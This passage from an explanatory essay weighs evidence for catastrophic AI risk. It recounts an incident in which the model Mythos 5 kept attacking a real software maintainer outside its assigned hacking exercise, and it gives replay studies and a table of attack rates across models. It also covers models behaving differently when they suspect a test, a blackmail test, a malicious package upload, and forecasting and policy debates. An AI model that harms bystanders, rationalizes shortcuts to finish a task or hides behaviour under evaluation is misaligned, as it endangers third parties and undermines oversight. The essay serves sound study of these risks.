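Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may simply have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. When a task is too long for a model's working memory, the model continues from a written summary of its progress. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either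 let the model continue or asked it about what it was doing.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it was left to continue the task, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

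The mistaken-identity explanation is therefore incomplete at best. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they admit that their evidence about training is indirect. They found that Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, such as the presence of a file that ordinary programmers use to guide AI assistants, but no clearly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. The direct order cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, which is more encouraging than the headlines suggested. With only 25 runs, though, the true rate under that order could be between about 3% and 31%.

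Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the transcript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### One hundred invented incidents

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model could attack an outsider instead of the assigned target. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

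| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
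| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

We can't use one row to predict another from the same company, as we could if each model were a good prototype of the next. By the usual statistical rule, 500 runs without an attack support an upper limit of about 0.6% on GPT-5.5's attack rate in exercises like these. OpenAI's next two models in the table reached 7% and 32%. Judging by the last column, part of the reason is that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to make an attack work. Its clean record therefore largely reflected a lack of ability, which a more capable model wouldn't share.

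The rate for Anthropic's models also rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Better training might explain the fall, but the newer models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. They raised that possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated and might have behaved differently on the real internet.

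Someone who is worried about AI can therefore explain away the zeros in the table by saying the models recognized a test, and someone who isn't can explain away the 60% by saying the exercise was artificial. Sceptics complain about claims that no observation can refute, and here their complaint applies to both sides.

### Are the failures harmless, and do they resemble the danger?

The simulated replays meet the first condition for a small-scale prototype, Krohn and Weyer's test of containment. They had no connection to the internet, and the researchers could stop them at any moment.

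The July incident doesn't meet that condition. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been acting on the public internet for about three days. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, which might not be enough against a more capable agent. Anthropic has described a separate incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install their software, despite clear evidence that the model was on the real internet.

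The realistic evidence came from accidents, while the tests that were safe to run were simulations, which some models recognized as such. This is the familiar conflict between making a test harmless and making it realistic. Unlike a uranium pile, though, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and more capable models will probably be better at detecting tests.

These failures may resemble what a much stronger system would do. Developers will probably build the next models by similar methods, and a model at any level of ability could justify a harmful shortcut in its reasoning and then take it. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these".

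There are also large differences. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a task people had given it, not to pursue some aim of its own. No agent attacked AISI's systems or tried to break out of its test environment, and none is reported to have resisted when AISI shut the runs down. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only hacking exercises and don't claim the results extend to other work.

These failures are more accurately described as evidence for individual steps of the argument than as prototypes of the whole danger. The evidence is strong for the first of the five steps, that people can't fully specify what they want. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave strangers alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. METR's measurements bear on the third step, although a twofold speed-up is a long way from an intelligence far beyond ours. The evidence for resistance to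 correction comes mainly from the blackmail test, which left out alternatives to blackmail. No trial has provided evidence for the last step, in which people lose control for good, and getting that evidence would mean letting it happen.

Nobody has a number for AI like the $k$ that Fermi used to judge how close his pile was to the threshold. We don't know how capable a system would have to be before people could no longer correct it, or how to measure how close a system is to that point.

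### Correcting early, or getting only one try

The optimistic reading of 2026 is that the process worked. Mythos 5 misbehaved, people noticed, nobody was hurt, and the rate of misbehavior in simulated exercises fell from 60% to 0.3% in the next version. AISI has tightened its control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. On this reading, more failures of this size would bring more corrections. Swoboda and colleagues list a related argument, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, among the three most common objections to the alarm. According to this argument, people should have many chances to step in on the way to catastrophe.

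Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the view that today's failures count as prototypes in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can learn only from AI that is too weak to overpower them, but their methods have to work the first time on AI that can. However many failures people fix beforehand, the first AI that could overpower them is in a situation that no earlier AI faced. A fix can also remove a symptom without removing its cause. The improvement in Anthropic's latest models would be an example if it comes mostly from the models recognizing tests.

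Both readings depend on whether failures will keep appearing at a scale people can survive as models get stronger, which nobody has measured. If they do, engineers will have many chances to learn from them, as they did with reactors, but they may have none if models gain the ability to resist correction at the same time as reasons to use it. The July incident gives some support to both readings. AISI caught the problem early, but it also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough, a kind of delay that is normal when a capability improves every few months.

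METR has given the clearest account of how much of today's safety comes from models' limited capabilities. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, would cause catastrophic harm. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). METR reviewed that judgement in October and agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR also questioned the report's methodology.

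An argument from limited capability can be sound, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever else is wrong with it. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and safety then depends on the two layers of protection in which METR had less confidence. The physicists who defended the LHC tried to ensure that if one argument failed, the next would still hold. METR's review suggests that Anthropic can't yet do that.

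### Can anyone put a number on it?

If trials can't settle the question, governments might ask experts for a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate risk by counting past car crashes, and astronomers use theory to calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no comparable theory of AI. The remaining method is subjective judgement, which they think makes intuition look more precise than it is. They added that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

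Skilled forecasters have good records on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, with good reason, that this skill carries over to rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a kind of catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. To show that 1% is too high, we would need about 300 comparable cases in which nothing happened, and there will never be that many for the end of human control.

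The best-designed attempt to forecast such dangers was a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-term questions. They forecast alone and then in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasons. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

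Surveys are also sensitive to wording. In 2023 Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one randomly chosen group how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen, so the respondents evidently weren't working from a settled estimate.

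However, there are reasonable replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. A government that declines to name a probability still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing about a danger that would kill everyone, it is acting as though the probability were extremely small. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended rough numbers, arguing that alternatives such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility" involve the same guesswork but make it harder to see. The AI Futures Project also objects to treating "speculative" risks as a category that policymakers can set aside.

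The disagreement may also matter less than it appears to. With 8 billion people alive, 0.38% means about 30 million expected deaths and 3% about 240 million. Either would justify any measure that requires little sacrifice and might help, as Fermi's ten per cent justified a few months of silence. The difference matters for measures that require large sacrifices, such as halting development for years. Both figures are medians of opinions, not bounds on the risk, and as Thorstad argued against the automatic 1%, high stakes don't make up for missing evidence.

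Some of the tournament's short-term questions can now be scored, and in 2025 the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' lower estimate of long-term risk therefore offers little comfort, but the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their fears for the long term, so these results don't justify adopting the experts' higher estimate.

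### How much evidence should policy demand?

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to regulate the largest AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report warned against waiting for harm to occur before acting. It pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that one would do enormous damage.

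This is true, and it shows that evidence can come from less than a full trial. But it makes the case for worrying about AI look too strong. By 1945 physicists had counted the neutrons from fission, run a reactor and worked out the critical mass, and they still tested the plutonium bomb because they weren't sure it would work. What we know about AI is more like what physicists knew about fission in early 1939, when there was a plausible mechanism and some suggestive measurements, and good physicists disagreed about whether the rest would follow. It made sense then to fund experiments and take precautions that required little sacrifice.

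The experts similarly recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check the models, that companies report dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. California adopted some of these recommendations in September 2025, with a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

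Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued more generally in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if regulators may act only on strong evidence, companies gain by not looking for any. They added that the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. They therefore favour rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Opponents worry about bad evidence. When AISI criticized the blackmail tests and others like them, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said publicly that the method seemed designed to grab headlines, Transformer reports. He had a point about the headlines, but the incident of 2026 is harder to dismiss in that way because AISI wasn't looking for it.

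Narayanan and Kapoor also support reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, because these measures help whether or not the worst fears are right. They oppose stronger measures favored by people who are more alarmed, such as allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models. They think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems. If they are right, the restriction is itself dangerous, and Hansson's symmetry test doesn't settle the question as easily as it did for mirror bacteria. Someone would have to compare the two dangers in detail, and most of the evidence for both is still about weaker systems than the ones in dispute.
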